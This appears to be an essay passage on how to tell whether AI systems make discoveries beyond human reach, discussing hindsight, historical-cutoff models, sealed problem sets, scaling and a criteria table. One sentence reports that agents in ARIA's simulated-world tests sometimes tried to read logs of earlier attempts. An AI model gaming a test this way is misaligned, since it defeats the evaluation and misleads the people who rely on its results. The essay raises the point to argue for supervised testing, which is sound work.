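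When a model makes good predictions without learning the theory behind them, people may still know that theory. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries* describes a study in which researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a model to predict the orbits of planets. The model predicted them well but had not learned the law of gravity, which Newton had published in 1687.

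People have also learned to control a process reliably without a theory that explains it. Since 1846, surgeons have used drugs to make patients unconscious, and scientists still disagree about how these drugs work. Doctors learned to use them safely mostly through trial and error.

### New questions and new theories

The most ambitious criterion is that *the system poses new questions or builds theories that reorganise a field*. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis thinks solving an existing conjecture is not enough, and that AI will have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, wants tests of whether models ask non-obvious questions. He suggests taking a recent discovery that the model should not yet know about and seeing whether it starts to ask the right questions.

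Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that deciding which definitions are worth making is half of a mathematician's work, and that no AI system yet does it. He knows of nothing that would prevent one from doing so, but thinks someone would still have to recognise a good choice. That could take years, because the best evidence of a good definition is that other researchers later use it on their own problems.

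The discovery of CRISPR's repeats shows that a question can reorganise a field without being hard to ask. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and a small group of colleagues at Osaka University were doing routine work on a gene in *E. coli* when they noticed an unusual series of repeated sequences beside it. They reported that they did not know the repeats' biological significance, a question whose answer eventually transformed genetics.

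### Why understanding comes too late as evidence

Following a solution can take far less effort than finding one, so people who understand a result may be wrong to feel that they could have found it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience in New York that 2^67 − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Anyone there could check the multiplication by hand in under an hour. Cole reportedly said that finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays", which is about 1,250 hours at eight hours a day.

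In Gowers's formula, 2^k + t, a reader who has the proof already has all k bits of the hint. How quickly the reader understands the proof is therefore evidence about t, the time an expert needs after the hints, but gives almost no information about 2^k, the time needed to search without them, which is usually much larger.

Reading can still help indirectly, since a specialist who understands every step can list the surprising ones and estimate k. The estimate will probably be too low, because a step often seems obvious once someone has seen it work.

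### Models that have not read the answer

To avoid hindsight, Hassabis has proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system that succeeded would be AGI.

Passing would be a great achievement, but it could not show that AI can do something people cannot, because Einstein had already developed the theory. The texts would also contain some of his early work on it, including his 1911 paper on how gravity bends light. The test would be most useful for measuring how much computing a discovery takes. Researchers could measure how much a system needed for each of ten famous discoveries, then compare that with what it needed for a problem that people had never solved.

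Several groups have begun to build the necessary models. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They suggest testing such models on later inventions, like Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper. So far they have tested whether similar models can learn to write Python programs from a few examples. All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the model took code that shifted letters forward and changed a plus to a minus so that it shifted them back.

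Keeping out later knowledge is difficult, because old books can have modern introductions and some documents carry the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered their texts, but the model still outputs some correct details of the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures such leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model correctly describes an event from after its cutoff, later text has probably leaked in.

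Old text is also scarce. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If a model that weak failed to find general relativity, we would learn little about the systems that solved open problems in 2026.

Experimenters can give away part of the answer even when the training texts do not. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model first trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Its developer then used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that 19th-century physics could not explain, such as light knocking electrons out of metal. Physicists in 1900 did not know which of their many puzzles would overturn the theory, so an experimenter who picks the right one out of 1,000 gives the model about ten bits of information they did not have.

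Some researchers use modern models and try to hide the answer from them. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, rewrite famous discoveries as puzzles without the field's usual terms. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this kind of disguise on a model with 20 billion parameters, which had to say which of two theories reinterpreted the existing evidence. The model chose correctly 87% of the time when the researchers named the theories, but only 48% of the time when they renamed everything, and guessing would give 50%. It still got Einstein's special relativity right every time, because the formula was recognisable whatever names the symbols had.

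Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes making a model forget a result, along with everything that leads directly to it, and then asking it to derive the result again. This doesn't require building a model from old texts, and Lean could check the new proof. But Yang reports no experiment and notes that models can often recover forgotten material after a little retraining. Researchers could also remove too much. If they deleted every lemma behind the unit distance disproof, the model would have to reinvent number theory that people already knew in the 1960s.

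A more practical method is to test models on findings that appeared after their training data ended. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of activity. They counted a discovery only if the model's output exactly matched an answer in the later data. In both fields, models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once.

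Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, models that make discoveries must also make false claims. If a fraction γ of a model's plausible new claims are true, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every false claim, so at γ = 1/10 it makes nine false claims for each discovery. A cutoff test therefore has to count the wrong answers. If a model proposed 1,000 theories of gravity, including Einstein's, people would still have most of the work to do, because they would have to find the right one.

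### Sealed problems for people and machines

The First Proof project has come closest to a sealed test in mathematics. In February, *First Proof* (2026) presented ten questions that mathematicians had come across in their own research and had solved, but whose answers they had never made public. In early tests, the best public models struggled with many of the questions when given one attempt. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some of the solutions people then submitted were nearly impossible to check, and that it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done alone.

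For a second set of ten problems, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and had experts check the answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) links to the human solutions, the AI solutions and the experts' reports. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, the best model got six or seven of the ten basically right. Nature concluded that the models had not matched top mathematicians.

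But the comparison with people was uneven. The organisers included only problems that a mathematician had already solved, which guaranteed people a perfect score. No other mathematicians tried the same ten problems under the same conditions.

A fairer test would use problems that nobody has solved. Organisers could choose 30 in one field and pay teams of 5, 20 and 80 mathematicians to work on all of them for a year. The teams could use ordinary software but not AI. AI systems would get the same papers as the teams, but no internet access. The teams' 105 person-years of work would cost $21 million at $200,000 each, which is not much more than the $15 million OpenAI put on its Navier–Stokes effort.

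Suppose the AI systems solved eight problems. If the three teams solved two, four and seven, a somewhat larger team would probably have caught up. If each team solved only one, adding people would seem to make little difference, at least within a year. A team might still succeed in ten years, since some people might first need to learn another field.

Organisers would also have to decide what counts as equal conditions for both sides. An AI company can run thousands of copies before a shared deadline, while the cost per attempt matters most if both sides have the same budget. Organisers should therefore report each side's time, spending and number of attempts, including failed ones.

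A test would have to keep AI away from the human teams. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares models with the fastest human solvers on 50 mathematical programming puzzles from a website. It estimates that GPT-5.4 had a 50% chance of solving a puzzle that took the fastest person about 2.7 hours. But the puzzles date from May 2025 to April 2026, and some of the fastest solvers may have used AI too.

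The AI side of the comparison needs supervision too. When Epoch AI tested the Google system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), its staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, so the developers never saw them. Britain's research agency ARIA (2026) tests models in simulated worlds whose rules they have to discover, and found that agents sometimes tried to read the logs of earlier attempts. Such worlds would suit a comparison between AI and people, because neither could have read about the rules beforehand.

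### Success plotted against computing power

Researchers can also give the same problems to several generations of models and plot each model's success against the computing it used. This would be a larger version of the controls Hoel demands. He accepts that some earlier version of ChatGPT could never have found the unit distance disproof, but says nobody knows which one.

Published scores show how fast models have improved, but they are hard to compare because the problem sets differ and companies rarely say how much computing they used. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that models solved about 2% of the FrontierMath problems when Epoch AI launched the test in December 2024, and between 10% and 25% within months of the first three levels being in place. On the hardest level, which Epoch AI added later, *AI co-mathematician* reports 23 correct answers out of 48 in May 2026. QbitAI reported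 that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September on a corrected set of 43 problems.

Levine and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using pairs of models with the same design, one trained only on old text and the other on the modern web. They gave each model 100 attempts at every programming problem. The models trained on old text improved slowly and steadily with more computing, but stayed far behind the modern ones, whose training text included a great deal of code. Over the range tested, training on relevant material therefore made a much larger difference than extra computing.

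A smooth rise in AI performance would suggest that adding more of the same computing gradually makes harder problems solvable. It would not show that more people could solve them, because a team's results might improve much more slowly as it added people. The average can also rise smoothly while performance on individual problems changes suddenly, if each model generation solves a few problems that earlier ones never solved.

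A jump in an AI's success rate does not establish a new capability either, because small gains at each step multiply over a long proof. In a 20-step proof, for example, raising the chance of getting each step right from 80% to 95% raises the chance of completing the proof from about 1% to 36%. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many apparent jumps in AI ability came from all-or-nothing scoring. To tell whether a jump reflects a new capability, researchers would have to score partial progress too.

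Researchers should also give the older models more attempts, as in the pass@k experiments, to see whether the new model has only saved labour. To compare people with the models, they would need to measure how the success rate of human teams changes with team size, which nobody has done.

Researchers can still run this test on the unit distance problem with models that finished training before May 2026 and have no internet access.

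### Keeping a result secret

An AI company could test the historical reading directly by delaying publication of a result and seeing whether people reached it on their own. The company could first publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file containing the proof. Nobody can work out the proof from the code. When the company releases the file, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the proof existed when the hash was published.

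Keeping a single theorem secret would show very little, because people might prove it the next month or in 50 years. A company with a large collection, such as the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October, could hold back 100 at random. If people proved five within two years and then continued to prove 5% of the remainder every two years, they would take about 27 years to prove half. The company would also have to keep the list of problems secret, since knowing that a problem has a solution is a hint, as it was for OpenAI with Navier–Stokes.

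Such a test faces serious objections. Other researchers could not use the results in the meantime, and in medicine a delay might harm patients. Many mathematicians now use AI, so their independent discoveries would no longer show what people can do alone. Companies also have good reasons to publish first.

Unpublished human work provides a limited substitute. If Mestre's account is right, his group had found the enzyme system before Claude did. Masullo's draft on the Riemann hypothesis no longer looks like a similar case. McBurnett reports that about 90 people and their coding agents have translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that are false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. So Masullo was not within a year of a proof, unless he had an unpublished way to establish that step.

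### The criteria applied to four results

The table's criterion about beating experts uses a budget of 100 experts for one year. For AlphaFold, the task is to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, without measuring it in a laboratory.

| Criterion | Unit distance disproof | Riemann proof | AlphaFold | Enzyme system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, concentrated human effort failed first | Not met: few people looked for a counterexample | Met: experts had tried since 1859, though rarely by this route | Met: expert teams had competed since 1994 | Not met: no failed search is known |
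| Beats 100 experts working for a year | Unknown: nobody tested a team, though Wood thinks a small one would have succeeded | Unknown: nobody tested a team | Met: every other team in the 2020 contest did far worse, after years of work | Not met: one person could examine all the enzymes in about 17 years |
| Uses concepts absent from earlier human work | Not met: it applies known number theory in a new place | Unknown: theta lifts are old, but experts have not fully assessed the long chain of them | Unknown: nobody has a full account of what its parameters represent | Not met: biologists already knew about such repeats and enzymes |
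| Experts cannot learn it when taught | Not met: mathematicians reused the approach within about a week | Unknown: experts are still working through it | Unknown: nobody has properly tried to teach people its way of predicting | Not met: people can see the repeats once someone points them out |
| Stays too long or intricate after simplification | Not met: the main proof takes a few pages | Unknown: people are still shortening and explaining it | Met: faster programs exist, but none that a person could work through by hand | Not met: the pattern is about 200 letters long |
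| Reliable biomedical prediction or control without a theory | Not met: it is not a biomedical result | Not met: it is not a biomedical result | Met: its confident predictions are often accurate, but nobody can state a rule that does as well | Not met: it does not yet predict or control anything |
| Poses new questions or reorganises a field | Not met: it answered Erdős's question, and people chose the next ones | Unknown: others have begun to extend it, but it is too early to judge | Not met: it changed how biologists work, but answered an old question | Unknown: nobody knows what the short RNAs do |

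AlphaFold meets four criteria, more than any other result in the table, but it would meet fewer if people could use a laboratory. The unit distance disproof meets none, although mathematicians had failed to find it for 80 years.

Several of the unknowns about the Riemann proof may be resolved. In late November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". By the end of the month Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had produced a readable 73-page account, which Claude drafted under his direction. It states which steps readers must still take on trust. Once experts have filled in those steps, they can judge whether the ideas are new and try to teach them to others. But they can no longer find out whether 100 number theorists would have found the proof in a year, because the people best qualified to try have now seen how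 it works.
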